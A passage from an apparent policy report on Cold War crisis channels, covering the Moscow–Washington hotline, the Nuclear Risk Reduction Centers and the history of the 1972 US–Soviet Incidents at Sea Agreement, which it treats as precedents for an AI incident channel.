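Simon and Simon count 11 known episodes in which one side or the other used the hotline during the Cold War. The next came in December 1971, during the war between India and Pakistan, when Nixon urged the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, to act quickly (Nixon, *Message From President Nixon to Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev*, 1971). Brezhnev already had a confidential channel to the White House, and Nixon proposed to continue the discussion there. Using the hotline mainly showed that Nixon thought the matter urgent. The Soviets replied only that they were still clarifying the circumstances in India (State Department, *Message From the Soviet Leadership to President Nixon*, 1971). Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, believed that the messages to Moscow had helped to save West Pakistan, but *Superpower Relations* contrasts his opinion with nearly every other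 account of the crisis.

On 23 October, during the 1973 Arab–Israeli war, Brezhnev used the hotline to accuse Israel of "treachery" for breaking a cease-fire (*Letter From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon*, 1973). Nixon answered 34 minutes after the first copy arrived, saying he understood that the Egyptians had broken it. The following night Brezhnev sent a far more dangerous letter (*Message From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon*, 1973). He proposed sending Soviet and American troops to Egypt together, and said that if the United States refused, the Soviet Union might have to consider acting alone. The White House put American forces on alert worldwide.

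That letter apparently did not come by hotline. The American copy has no hotline label, unlike the previous day's letter, and Kissinger's staff filed it with his correspondence with the Soviet ambassador. The document notes in the State Department's *Arab-Israeli Crisis and War, 1973* show that Nixon's answer went by hand to the Soviet embassy at 5:40 a.m. Brezhnev also backed down through the ambassador. In *From the Journal of A.F. Dobrynin* (Dobrynin 1973), the ambassador records sending Brezhnev's offer to cooperate on observers, and Kissinger's evident satisfaction with it.

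The argument moved to the hotline two days later. In *Hotline Message From President Nixon to Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev*, Nixon quoted the threat back (with one word wrong) and said Washington had taken it seriously. In the most dangerous hours of the 1973 crisis, the two governments seem to have relied on an ambassador rather than the hotline, though histories often list 1973 among the hotline's successes. *Stumbling Toward Armageddon* (Radchenko 2018) attributes the scare more to bad crisis management than to any Soviet plan to weaken American influence.

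In December 1979 President Jimmy Carter used the hotline to protest against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. In Alpha History's version of the message, he called the invasion a clear threat to peace and rejected the explanation that the Afghan government had invited the troops in. UPI (1979) was reporting the substance of the message by 29 December. On the same day the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, approved a reply over the same link. The minutes in the University of Maryland's *Reply to an appeal of President Carter about the issue of Afghanistan* (1979) include the opening, in which Moscow said it could not agree "in any way" with Carter's assessment. In the closing lines, published by the Wilson Center (1979), it hoped that outside events would not disturb relations between the two countries. Neither leader had misunderstood the other, and the exchange changed nothing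 in Afghanistan.

### What the archives can and cannot prove

The archives prove that leaders sent these messages, and for 1967 they also show who read them and what some of the readers did next. They cannot show that war would have broken out without the messages. The *Liberty* message prevented a clash only if the Soviet Union or Egypt would otherwise have noticed the aircraft, misread their purpose and attacked before the fleet recalled them or the embassy passed on the telephone call. That was possible, but no document shows anyone preparing such an attack.

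The Soviet side is especially hard to study because the Politburo recorded its decisions but not the arguments behind them, and Soviet officials sometimes wrote documents with later readers in mind. Simon and Simon suspect that Moscow drafted Kosygin's first message before the war began, perhaps to gain time for its allies, though they treat Soviet intentions as an open question.

American recollections also call for some caution. Thompson and Helms gave their accounts more than a year after the events. According to Jewish Virtual Library's *Senate Foreign Relations Committee Sessions*, Secretary of State Dean Rusk told senators that the hotline had served its purpose over the *Liberty* because Washington then thought Egypt had probably attacked the ship. But in his message, Johnson named Israel as the attacker.

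### Better equipment and a duty to warn

On 30 September 1971 the two governments signed an agreement to add satellites to the hotline. It provided for two satellite circuits and more terminals in each country, according to Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*. They also kept a cable. The next upgrade added fax machines so that leaders could send maps and charts, according to Aerospace Corporation's *Agreement Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet* (1984). A further agreement in 2008 moved the link to a secure computer network with email. Simon and Simon note that the link can now carry video too, which brings back the risks of live conversation that the original planners wanted to avoid.

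In the Accident Measures Agreement, signed on the same day in 1971 as the agreement to improve the equipment, each government promised to guard its nuclear weapons against accidental or unauthorised use. Each also promised to tell the other at once about an unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear explosion, or if its warning systems detected unidentified objects or signs of interference. Each had to give advance notice of missile tests that would go beyond its own territory in the other's direction. They would use the hotline for urgent messages.

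The 1963 memorandum left leaders free to say nothing, as Johnson and Kosygin did for three weeks before the 1967 war. The 1971 agreement required them to communicate in specified situations, but it still relied on each government to report its own accidents, and neither could inspect the other to check.

### The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers

In the 1980s the American senators John Warner, who had signed INCSEA, and Sam Nunn campaigned for a channel that did not involve the leaders. In September 1987 the two governments agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow, and the centers began work the following spring. Their staff exchange notices in standard formats, day and night. A president would probably not want to hear about every missile test, but a duty officer can receive the notice, check that it is complete and pass it on. This makes the centers a closer precedent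 than the presidents' hotline for some of the work of an AI incident channel.

The centers first carried notices of missile launches, which the Accident Measures Agreement and INCSEA already required, and either side could add other messages as a gesture of goodwill. A treaty abolishing intermediate-range missiles added notices about inspections and the destruction of weapons. A 1988 agreement required at least 24 hours' warning of every launch of a long-range ballistic missile from land or sea. Later treaties on strategic weapons added many more notices. Under New START, the last of these treaties, the two sides had exchanged more than 25,000 by early 2023. In 2013 they added warnings about cyber incidents. According to American press reports, the Obama administration used that channel in October 2016 to warn Russia against interfering with the presidential election.

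The centers widened in the sense that they handled more subjects, though their authority stayed the same. Schmitter calls this spill-around. But most of the new notices came from treaties that other people had negotiated for other reasons. The centers made those treaties easier to carry out, but there is little sign that they caused them. The list of notices also grew fastest between 1987 and 1991, when Mikhail Gorbachev was changing Soviet foreign policy in almost every field. The cyber notices are better evidence of growth from within, since no cyber treaty required them and officials chose the centers because they already worked.

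### The links since 2022

The centers stayed open after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START and stopped sending the notices the treaty required, but said it would keep giving warning of launches under the 1988 agreement. Later that year the United States withheld most of its own New START notices and also kept giving launch warnings.

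Two events in November 2024 illustrate the difference between the presidents' hotline and the risk reduction centers. On 20 November the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that the secure line between the two presidents existed but was not in use. The next day Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. It had warned the United States through the centers about half an hour earlier, and the Pentagon confirmed receiving the warning. The 1988 agreement did not cover a missile of that range, so Russia was not obliged to send the notice. The notice was useful because a warning system may not be able to identify a missile's warhead type or exact target in the first few minutes after launch.

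The presidents can still talk when the hotline is idle, and Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin spoke by telephone several times in 2025. The agreements of 1987 and 1988 do not depend on New START and did not end when it expired in February 2026. However, its expiry ended the legal basis for most of the centers' remaining traffic between the two countries. The centers are now left mainly with launch warnings, which is close to the list they started with.

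## How the Incidents at Sea Agreement was negotiated and works

The Incidents at Sea Agreement covers encounters in which the hotline could not help a captain, such as a foreign destroyer turning across the ship's bow. Negotiators needed only two short rounds of talks, but the United States first waited more than two and a half years for the Soviet Union to agree to meet.

### Games of chicken

In the first fifteen years after the Second World War, most dangerous encounters happened in the air. American aircraft flew along the edge of the Soviet Union, and sometimes over it, to take photographs and record electronic signals, and Soviet forces attacked some of them. Redden and Saunders (2012), in *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions*, cite a count of more than 200 American airmen lost in such incidents. They argue that these incidents were nevertheless unlikely to spread, because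 only a few aircraft took part, in places both sides knew, and ground controllers directed the pilots throughout. By contrast, encounters at sea in the late 1960s could involve many ships close together, almost anywhere in the world.

The Americans also provoked the Soviets. In 1962 Elmo Zumwalt, who later became the head of the US Navy, commanded the warship *Dewey* in an encounter with a Soviet frigate in the Baltic. He described such encounters as "an extremely dangerous, but exhilarating, running game of chicken", according to a paper by Winkler in the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Conflict and Cooperation* (1996). Official American statements always blamed the Russians, but Zumwalt admitted that both sides played. Besides the mock attacks, American captains complained about Soviet ships that fired flares or cut across a carrier's path while its aircraft were landing. The Soviet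 navy objected especially to American jets that flew low over its ships.

The American public took notice in May 1967, when a second Soviet destroyer hit the *Walker* the day after the first collision. Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, wanted the government to consider letting the navy open fire in such cases. President Johnson proposed talks instead. Winkler dates the proposal to 16 April 1968, a few weeks later than FAS does. A Soviet aircraft crashed near the American carrier *Essex* the following month, but Moscow still did not accept the offer.

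Incidents then became much rarer between late 1968 and the end of 1969, according to Redden and Saunders, who think that American expressions of concern were one cause. The two navies could evidently restrain themselves without an agreement, which makes it harder to credit INCSEA with all of the later improvement. But in 1970 the Soviet navy held Okean 70, an exercise with more than 200 vessels in several oceans, and both navies went back to harassing each other.

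### Moscow accepts

On 10 November 1970, the Soviet Union accepted the American proposal for talks on incidents at sea. Boris Klosson, the senior American diplomat in Moscow at the time, was at the Foreign Ministry to discuss a small plane that had lost its way in a storm in October and landed in Soviet Armenia. The Soviet authorities had held its passengers, two American generals and a Turkish colonel, for almost three weeks. During the meeting, an official, Georgi Korniyenko, told Klosson that the "competent organs" were now ready to talk about incidents at sea.

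Klosson sent Washington two guesses about the reason. The Soviets might have wanted a friendly gesture involving the military to make up for the affair of the generals, or the collision with the *Ark Royal* might have prompted them to act. The Hampton Roads Naval Museum favours the *Ark Royal* explanation, but the collision had happened only the evening before. Winkler rejects that explanation in a 1996 paper, arguing that no government bureaucracy reacts that quickly. Winkler thinks the generals' release merely gave Moscow a good moment to announce a decision it had made for other reasons.

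Korniyenko suggested meeting in early 1971, but the American government had not yet decided what it wanted. In February the National Security Council's *National Security Study Memorandum 119* (1971) ordered a study of possible proposals, particularly their effect on military operations and intelligence. On 26 May the White House issued its directive on the talks, according to a list kept by the Federation of American Scientists.

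### What each side wanted

The first round of talks took place in Moscow in October 1971. John Warner, then the second-ranking civilian in the US Navy, led the American delegation. The two sides soon agreed on most points, but the Soviets wanted the agreement to set fixed minimum distances for ships and aircraft to keep from each other.

The Americans refused to agree to a fixed minimum distance for two reasons. First, they collected a lot of intelligence by getting close to Soviet ships, and a fixed distance would have pushed them back. American naval intelligence believed the Soviets would lose less, because American ships made hundreds of visits to foreign ports and let the public on board, while Soviet ships were much harder to inspect. Second, governments were negotiating over the law of the sea at the time, and the Americans feared that a fixed distance would set a dangerous precedent,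 presumably by suggesting that a warship could close off part of the open ocean.

The Soviets gave way on fixed distances in return for a promise to look at the question again, according to Moss, writing for the U.S. Naval Institute. The agreement included this promise and set up a committee to study whether fixed distances would work in practice. Soviet delegations raised the subject at later annual reviews, and the Americans never changed their position, although some told Winkler that the request was probably sincere. In 2016 Admiral Vladimir Komoyedov, a former commander of Russia's Black Sea Fleet, was still complaining that the agreement did not specify a minimum distance.

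Moss thinks the Russians may now be right, at least about aircraft. Radar and satellite navigation make distances easy to measure, and a plane no longer has to come close to a ship to watch it. American captains have a duty to defend their ships against "demonstrated hostile intent", and it is hard to judge a pilot's intent when an attack aircraft passes at deck level. With an agreed minimum distance, both the pilot and the captain would at least know when the pilot had broken a rule.

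Encounters between aircraft were the other unsettled issue in 1971. Warner's instructions did not allow him to discuss them, and the Soviets agreed to leave them for later. According to a White House memorandum by Sonnenfeldt (1971), *NSSM on US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Talks*, Warner thought the provisional text already met all the main American objectives, but he expected Moscow to withhold final approval until the United States made some concession on aircraft. Kissinger (1971), in *National Security Study Memorandum 140*, then ordered another study, which was to cover American flights near Soviet planes and ships. The final agreement does cover aircraft that approach other aircraft, so the United States seems to have changed its position.

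The United States insisted on leaving out any rules for encounters between submarines, according to Smith in *Incidents-At-Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*. Smith does not give the reason, but submarines depend on secrecy, and an American captain who complained about a Soviet submarine's behaviour would have revealed that an American one was there. The omission left a considerable gap, since submerged submarines can collide too.

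The second round took place in Washington in May 1972, just before Nixon left for the Moscow summit. Warner, by then Secretary of the Navy, signed the agreement with Gorshkov on 25 May.

### The rules in plain words

The table paraphrases the main rules as summarized in *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area* (Raynova, 2016) and adds the practical reason for each.

| Situation | Rule | Why it matters |
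|---|---|---|
| Two ships meet | Stay well clear and follow the Rules of the Road, the traffic code for all ships | Each captain can predict what the other will do |
| The other navy's ships sail in formation | Do not hinder their movements | One intruder can force several ships to turn at once |
| Shipping lanes are busy | Do not manoeuvre where an official traffic scheme applies | Merchant ships may have no room to get out of the way |
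| One ship is watching another | Keep far enough away to avoid a collision | Following a ship is legal, but crowding it is dangerous |
| Weapons are in range | Do not aim guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side, or launch objects towards it | A captain cannot tell a rehearsal from an attack |
| Ships meet at night | Do not shine lights on the other ship's bridge | Glare blinds the people who are steering |
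| A ship is launching aircraft or taking on supplies | Do not get in its way | It cannot easily turn or stop |
| Aircraft approach ships or other aircraft | Use the greatest caution, with no mock attacks, no stunts over ships and no dropping of hazardous objects nearby | A pilot can cover the last few miles before a crew has time to think |
| Submarines are exercising nearby | Warn other vessels by signal | Other captains cannot see them |

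These rules do not stop one navy from spying on the other. A surveillance ship must not "embarrass" the ship it is following, which in nautical usage means it must not hamper that ship's movements. The agreement protects both ships because both have to behave predictably.

Captains also have to announce what they are doing. They use the International Code of Signals, in which flags, lights or radio messages have the same meaning in every language, along with some special signals that the two navies agreed on. One of these, IR followed by the number 1, means "I am engaged in oceanographic operations". A carrier must signal before it begins to launch or land aircraft, so that captains nearby know why it is about to turn into the wind.

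The agreement requires each navy to warn of planned dangers, such as missile tests, three to five days in advance. FAS says this applies "as a rule", which leaves some room for exceptions. The navies give the warning through ordinary radio broadcasts to mariners, so fishing boats and merchant ships hear it too.

The agreement uses general phrases such as "well clear" and "greatest caution", so two honest captains can disagree about whether either of them broke the rule. A general standard still suits the sea better than a fixed distance would, because a gap that is safe for two frigates in calm water may be reckless for a carrier in a storm. The agreement also predates some of the hazards crews now face. Eleven other NATO members later signed similar agreements with Moscow, most of which ban the harmful use of lasers, but the American one has no such clause.

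### The 1973 protocol

On 22 May 1973, in Washington, the two governments signed a protocol extending the ban on mock attacks to nonmilitary ships. The protocol grew out of procedures set up the year before. FAS traces it to the first meeting of the committee on fixed distances, while Winkler, in *Trust Began with a Lie*, traces it to the first annual review, which began in Washington on 14 May. Both can be right, since the committee was supposed to send its recommendations to the review for a decision. The committee never produced the fixed distances the Soviets wanted, but it did help to protect their merchant ships, whose treatment had been another Soviet grievance.

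### Following one complaint

In the spring of 1980 the US Navy sent the *Harlan County*, a tank landing ship, to watch Soviet anti-submarine exercises in the Barents Sea. The United States claimed that Soviet ships and aircraft broke the agreement six times between 11 and 18 April.

A complaint begins with a report from the ship or aircraft. The U.S. Navy's *Update to Navy-Wide OPTASK Visual Information* (2022), a message to all its commands, describes the current procedure. A regional command checks each recorded encounter against the agreement and must report any violation within 15 days, even if the encounter seemed "safe and professional", which is a separate test. A mock attack from beyond visual range may leave no photographs. Navy headquarters evaluates doubtful cases before the next annual review.

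The navy sent this message on 8 March 2022, less than two weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, because crews were reporting too few incidents. The underreporting weakened the American position at the reviews. A delegation that brings far fewer complaints than the other side will have trouble persuading anyone that the other side is the problem, whatever actually happened at sea.

Under the agreement, the US Navy then sends its complaint to the Soviet naval attaché, an officer stationed at the embassy in Washington, and the Soviet navy sends its complaints to the American attaché in Moscow. In the *Harlan County* case, American navy officials protested to the Soviet attaché, Rear Admiral Sakulkin. Two more incidents followed, on 20 and 26 April. A protest sometimes gets quicker results. In 1983 the Soviet navy stopped interfering with the search for the wreck of the Korean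 airliner after the Americans complained in this way.

The annual review was due to open in Moscow on 12 May. Admiral Thomas Hayward, the head of the US Navy, considered postponing it, and another admiral asked the Defense Department to approve a ninety-day delay if Hayward wanted one. M. J. Cifrino, a legal adviser, objected that the Soviets could treat a postponement as a breach and demand to renegotiate the whole agreement. The review was also the place to seek redress for violations, so it made little sense to cancel it because of them. The department did not approve the delay, and the delegation went to Moscow to discuss the *Harlan County* and other incidents.

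Winkler does not record whether the Soviets admitted fault in this case. The review has no judge and cannot impose a penalty, but it can bring a pattern of behavior to the attention of officers senior enough to change it. Lehman, the US navy secretary, said in 1983 that when one kind of Soviet harassment kept recurring, the Americans raised it at the next review "and those practices stopped". The Soviets in turn objected to how American fighters approached their bombers, and the Americans changed their procedures. Lehman had an interest in making his navy's agreement look good, but his account is more believable because it includes changes his own side had to make, not only Soviet misconduct.

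### Why officers ran it

Most disputes under INCSEA are about seamanship. An admiral can admit that a young captain turned too late without conceding anything about Afghanistan or Berlin, and another admiral will understand the explanation. A foreign ministry that received the same complaint would have to consider how an admission might affect its other disputes.

Vice Admiral J. P. Weinel, who led the American delegation at the first review in 1973, wanted to keep the talks to this kind of business. He told his officers not to boast, look down on the Russians or try to learn secrets. They were to accept that the Russians might sometimes be right, and to be completely honest with them. The Soviet delegation's luggage went missing on the way from New York. When its leader, Admiral Vladimir Alekseyev, demanded to know where it was, Weinel replied that the Americans had not finished searching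 it. This was untrue, but Alekseyev calmly ordered breakfast, and for the rest of the visit he told people that Weinel was an honest man whom he trusted completely.

The talks attracted little attention. Smith believes that the negotiators could finish in two nine-day sessions because naval staffs discussed practical matters away from political attention. The signing was unlikely to attract much attention either, because it was one of nearly a dozen at the Moscow summit, where Nixon and Brezhnev also agreed to limit missile defences and long-range nuclear weapons. Senior officers still run the reviews. A rear admiral represented the United States at the annual consultations in Moscow (U.S. Navy, *Annual INCSEA Consultations*, 2021).

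Winkler's dissertation, *Cold War at sea*, concludes that these contacts between the navies did more to change their behaviour than ordinary diplomacy had. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the diplomats, who dealt with aircraft shootdowns in the 1950s, when relations were worse and the two sides had not agreed on any rules.

The officers controlled the routine business, but within limits that their governments had set. Warner was a civilian, the White House decided what he could offer, and the agreement is between the two governments even though navy leaders signed it. Kissinger's study had considered a simple understanding between the two navies instead. In 1980 some of the strongest pressure to delay the review came from admirals, and a lawyer helped to talk them out of it.

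### Why the Soviet Union agreed

The United States had wanted talks since 1968, and Redden and Saunders propose three reasons Moscow changed its mind: fear that an incident would escalate, the growing similarity of the two sides' surveillance, and détente, the easing of relations in the early 1970s. They think fear of escalation probably mattered most, but say there is too little information to weigh the three exactly. Winkler adds the inexperience of Soviet captains, the vulnerability of Soviet merchant ships, and the Soviet navy's wish for prestige.

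Fear of escalation plausibly explains the timing, but this is mostly an inference from circumstances. The Okean 70 exercise had shown how many warships could end up in the same waters, where a collision between two of them might draw in the rest. Both countries also had far more nuclear weapons than in the 1950s. But collisions had been dangerous in 1968 too, when Moscow ignored the American offer.

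The best direct evidence for this fear comes from a conversation at a party in Leningrad, which the American delegation visited during the first round of talks. Captain Robert Congdon met a Soviet ship's commander there who was so nervous that his hands shook. The senior Soviet officer who was interpreting took Congdon aside and explained that rapid growth had forced the Soviet navy to choose between retraining older officers from its coastal fleet and promoting young ones who already knew the new missile ships. It had promoted the young ones, and its leaders worried that some lacked the maturity and ship-handling skill for the job. The officer said this was one reason for inviting the Americans.

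This is the closest evidence to a Soviet explanation of the decision, and it is consistent with the demand for fixed distances, since a nervous captain can follow a number more easily than a phrase like "well clear". But Congdon was paraphrasing from memory about twenty years later. The interpreter was speaking to a foreign officer at a reception with toasts, and may not have known what the leadership had discussed.

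The change in surveillance is well documented. By the late 1960s, Soviet intelligence ships and long-range Bear aircraft were regularly operating off both American coasts and following American fleets, much as the Americans had long done to them. Soviet crews had become as vulnerable to harassment as American ones, so both sides could gain from rules that made spying safer. In the harassment game, two navies could now retaliate instead of one. The final text fits this explanation well because it regulates surveillance without banning it. American documents confirm that intelligence shaped the US negotiating position, but Redden and Saunders can only presume that Moscow valued what its ships collected enough to want the ships protected.

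Détente explains why the two governments signed the agreement better than it explains why Moscow agreed to talks. The first round took place in the same week that the governments announced Nixon's visit, and the second ended just in time for the summit, where both leaders wanted agreements to sign. When Moscow accepted the talks in November 1970, relations were less friendly. The two governments had just spent weeks arguing over the captured generals, and Klosson had boycotted the Soviet Union's main national celebration in protest. But talks on limiting nuclear weapons had already begun, so Moscow had some reason to think that military agreements with Washington were possible.

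The Soviet Union had good reason to want protection for its merchant ships. At the end of the Second World War, its merchant fleet could carry about two million tons of cargo, mostly along the coast. By the early 1970s it could carry more than thirteen million tons and was the sixth largest in the world, far more than the Soviet navy could protect. Gorshkov accused American warplanes of intimidating cargo ships, and Kissinger later wrote that in the spring of 1972 the White House had considered harassing Soviet ships on their way to Cuba. But the Soviet Union signed the agreement without that protection and had to wait another year for the protocol, which suggests that merchant ships were not its most urgent concern.

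The evidence that prestige mattered to the Soviet navy comes largely from how it behaved after the agreement. The navy had long ranked below the other Soviet services, and INCSEA made it the only one with a direct relationship with its American counterpart. Its delegations kept many of the same members from year to year and were willing to admit violations. Edward Melanson, an American captain who took part in the reviews, thought the Americans regarded INCSEA as a technical agreement, while the Soviet navy valued it for setting the navy apart from the other services. Steve Kime, a former American naval attaché in Moscow, suggested that the agreement also made the Soviet navy look like an equal in the eyes of other countries, at a time when a British defence minister was boasting that its ships would sink within minutes of war starting.

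Kime was speculating, and none of this shows that the navy's ambitions led Moscow to accept the talks in 1970. The leadership could have refused them regardless of what Gorshkov wanted. Prestige better explains why the Soviet navy took such care of the agreement once it had one than why Moscow agreed to talk.

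## How the Incidents at Sea Agreement fared when relations were bad

INCSEA renews automatically every three years unless one side gives six months' notice that it is leaving, so neither government has ever had to decide to keep it, and it could stay in force long after both had stopped using it. For the agreement to work, crews have to follow the rules, each navy has to answer the other's complaints, and the two delegations have to meet every year. The political shocks since 1972 did little to threaten the agreement's legal force, but several put this cooperation in doubt.

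### The 1973 war

The agreement was sixteen months old when Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in October 1973. American and Soviet warships crowded into the eastern Mediterranean, and later that month Washington put its forces on alert worldwide. Winkler, in *Cold War at sea*, calls the war the first major test of the agreement and judges that the agreement passed.

Both governments still had a stake in détente, so the war tested how crews behaved more than whether the two sides would keep meeting. The next review took place in Moscow the following year. When Admiral Weinel stepped off his plane, he noticed the Soviet officers looking at their watches. Winkler reports that Weinel's luggage arrived about four minutes later, and that Admiral Alekseyev, who had lost his own bags on the way to Washington, proudly told him he could collect it.

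### The decision to go to Moscow in 1980

After Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December 1979, the Carter administration cut back many of its dealings with Moscow. Officials in the Defense Department's international security office considered postponing the INCSEA review due in Moscow the following May, or moving it to a neutral city such as Vienna. Their reason at that stage was Afghanistan, not anything involving ships.

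The *Harlan County* incidents then gave the US Navy its own grievance. On 29 April, less than two weeks before the review was due to open, Vice Admiral S. R. Foley asked David McGiffert, the assistant secretary of defense for international security affairs, for the option of delaying it by ninety days. Some civilians had considered a delay to punish the Soviet government, while some admirals now wanted the option because of what Soviet crews had done.

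Cifrino, the legal adviser, answered that legally a delay could reopen the whole agreement, and that in practice the review was the place to take complaints. In a new negotiation the Soviets would presumably have demanded fixed distances again. Winkler credits Cifrino's reasoning with settling the matter, and the delegation was in Moscow two weeks after Foley's letter.

The Americans held the 1980 review but cut back the hospitality. Reviews usually lasted ten days and included a goodwill tour of the host country. This one lasted five days and had no tour, according to a State Department memorandum in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Navy* folder. Rear Admiral Robert Hilton remembered a dinner given by the Soviet navy's vice chief and a reception given in return by the American ambassador. The Soviet officers were offended, and they kept pointing out that their navy had not invaded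 Afghanistan. This was self-serving but true, and treating the navies' business as separate from the war suited both sides.

### The Reagan administration keeps the arrangement

Ronald Reagan took office in January 1981 promising a harder line towards Moscow, and the next review was due in Washington that May. In April the State Department told the White House it supported a Defense Department proposal to invite the Soviets on the same reduced terms. In its memorandum, the department noted that the two navies had met every year "without fail", whatever the state of relations. It also credited the agreement with a dramatic fall in dangerous incidents, but gave no figures.

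The National Security Council's staff consulted Dennis Blair, who had attended one of the reviews. Blair thought it would be a mistake to cancel the only standing channel between the two navies, and described the talks as short, businesslike and free of ideology. He said the Soviets valued them more than the Americans did, as "a membership badge in the superpower navy club". The staff recommended going ahead with the talks, partly because their scope was so limited and partly to keep up some public contact with the Soviet Union. Richard Allen, Reagan's national security adviser, agreed.

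The hospitality remained modest. In 1979 the Soviet delegation toured New York and Newport, and in 1981 it saw the Smithsonian museums and a home and garden centre in the Virginia suburbs. In 1982 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger forbade the American delegation to spend a night outside Moscow. According to Winkler, the talks themselves were cordial every year from 1981 to 1983.

### The search for Flight 007

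On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007 west of Sakhalin Island. INCSEA's rules do not cover civilian aircraft, but they did apply when Soviet ships then tried to obstruct the American and Japanese vessels searching for the wreck. Rear Admiral Ronald Kurth, who took part in many of the annual reviews, later called this a very severe challenge to the agreement.

The Americans protested through the agreement's complaint procedure. Admiral Foley, who had asked for the option of a delay in 1980, now commanded the Pacific Fleet. He recalled that the Americans told the Soviets to "cut it out" if the agreement meant anything, and that the Soviets did. In a conversation quoted in Winkler's paper for the Naval History and Heritage Command, Kurth said that the Soviet delegation at the next review, in May 1984, was open about what its ships had done and eager to restore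 confidence.

This is the clearest known case of INCSEA changing behaviour during a crisis, but it rests on the memories of two American admirals, neither of whom says how quickly the harassment stopped. Soviet ships may also have had less reason to interfere as the search went on.

### The review the Soviets refused to attend

On 24 March 1985, a Soviet sentry in East Germany shot and killed Major Arthur Nicholson, an American officer whose unit was allowed to observe Soviet forces there. US Army investigators concluded that Soviet leaders had condoned, if not ordered, the killing, according to *The Last American Killed During the Cold War Was an Army Major* (2026). Mikhail Gorbachev had been the Soviet leader for less than two weeks.

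Senior officers from the two countries met unannounced on 12 April, reportedly to discuss the killing and how to prevent another (Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1985)). The two militaries could evidently still meet when they wanted to. The INCSEA review was due in Washington a few weeks later, but Weinberger had the Soviets told that there would be no social events, and they refused to come.

Soon afterwards, the Los Angeles Times editorial *Weinberger Scuttles Sense* reported that Weinberger had consulted neither the Secretary of State nor the national security adviser, and had overruled the navy's protests. His reason was that socialising would be inappropriate while the Soviet Union refused to apologise or pay compensation. The editorial accepted that the Soviets had pulled out in a huff, but argued that Weinberger should have foreseen this.

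The Soviets had accepted a reduced programme in 1980 and 1981 but refused this one, probably because it offered their officers less. In 1980 they were the hosts and could still give a dinner, and in 1981 they saw some museums. In 1985 their officers would have crossed the Atlantic only for meetings, as guests of a defence secretary who was making a point. If Blair was right about the membership badge, the Soviet navy's pride in the relationship usually protected the agreement but also made its officers quick to take offence.

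It is unclear whether the two navies met later that year. A photograph caption in one of Winkler's articles calls the 2012 meeting the 40th annual review, which would be correct only if they had missed none since 1973, but the caption writer may have been thinking of the agreement's fortieth anniversary. Either way, the rules stayed in force and neither government moved to withdraw. During the Cold War, the yearly meetings came closest to lapsing over cancelled dinners and sightseeing, which neither side can have thought more important than avoiding collisions.

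### The Black Sea in 1988

On 12 February 1988 two American warships, the *Yorktown* and the *Caron*, sailed through waters off Crimea that the Soviet Union claimed. They were exercising innocent passage, the right of a foreign ship to cross a country's territorial sea if it does nothing threatening there. The United States was sending ships through such waters to test Soviet claims. Two Soviet warships deliberately ran into the *Yorktown* and the *Caron*, and the *Yorktown* reported minor damage.

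The collisions fell outside INCSEA's scope, even though the agreement existed to stop American and Soviet warships from hitting each other. It covered the high seas, and the collisions took place in territorial waters. Nor did they happen because a captain misjudged a distance or misread a signal. *Naval Incident Management in Europe, East Asia and South East Asia* (Anthony, Su and Saalman, 2023) separates the technical risk of ships manoeuvring too close together from incidents that one side uses to contest the law. INCSEA's rules were written for the first kind and could not settle whether the *Yorktown* had a right to be there.

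The two governments settled the question of innocent passage, a serious gap in INCSEA's coverage, without expanding INCSEA. In 1989 they issued a joint statement, known as the Uniform Interpretation, setting out how they both understood the relevant law. Moss, writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, notes that the statement had more to do with the law of the sea than with INCSEA and left the old argument about fixed distances unresolved.

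### What protected the agreement

The reviews probably continued mainly because they were useful. Bad relations brought more harassment, which gave both navies more to complain about and more reason to meet. Cifrino made this practical argument in 1980, and Foley relied on much the same logic in 1983. An agreement on student exchanges or joint research lacks this protection, because a government angry with its rival can do without either for a few years.

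The navies' interest in the agreement also helped, though it was less steady than the agreement's admirers sometimes suggest. In 1980 American admirals asked for the option of delaying the review, and civilians in the Defense Department turned them down. By 1985 the navy was defending the review against the secretary of defense. The navy's experience in the search for Flight 007 may explain the change, though that is a guess.

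The effect of low visibility is harder to assess. Officials made the decisions of 1980 and 1981 in memoranda that hardly anyone outside the government saw, and no politician had to defend meeting Soviet admirals. In 1985, after a widely reported killing, Weinberger wanted his disapproval to be noticed. But the National Security Council's staff had counted public contact with Moscow as an argument for the talks, so low visibility cannot be the whole explanation.

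The reviews also came with extras, such as a tour of New York, that an American official could cancel in protest without disrupting the complaints procedure. Schmitter's model of encapsulation predicts small adjustments of this kind. They worked only when the other side was willing to accept them, which it was not in 1985.

### After Crimea

After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, American and NATO ships sailed more often in the Baltic and Black seas to reassure nearby allies. Anthony and colleagues report that the Russian navy watched them closely and that encounters became more frequent. Some were very close. In April 2016, for example, two Russian attack aircraft repeatedly flew low over the American destroyer *Donald Cook* in the Baltic.

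Moss also cites a 2014 American defence law that forbade cooperation between the two militaries as an obstacle to revising INCSEA. The law did not permanently stop the reviews, however. The Americans described them as professional discussions of an existing agreement, which presumably made them easier to reconcile with the law.

On 8 June 2016 the delegations met in Moscow. Admiral John Richardson, the head of the US Navy, said the Americans told the Russians there that close passes were "just not helpful" and could end in a collision (Stars and Stripes (2016)). TASS, the Russian state news agency, and U.S. European Command's *US Navy Statement on INCSEA* (2017) place the meeting in Moscow, though Stars and Stripes put it in Naples.

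The complaint does not seem to have had the effect Foley remembered from 1983. In February 2017 a Russian aircraft passed within 200 yards of the destroyer *Porter* in the Black Sea, at 300 feet and more than 500 knots. That November a Russian fighter came within 50 feet of an American patrol plane. These incidents may have been exceptions, but the Americans had just objected to the same kind of behaviour.

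Moss mentions past breaks of several years between meetings but doesn't date them, and it is unclear whether the navies met in 2014 or 2015. The record after 2015 is much better.

| Year | Review |
|---|---|
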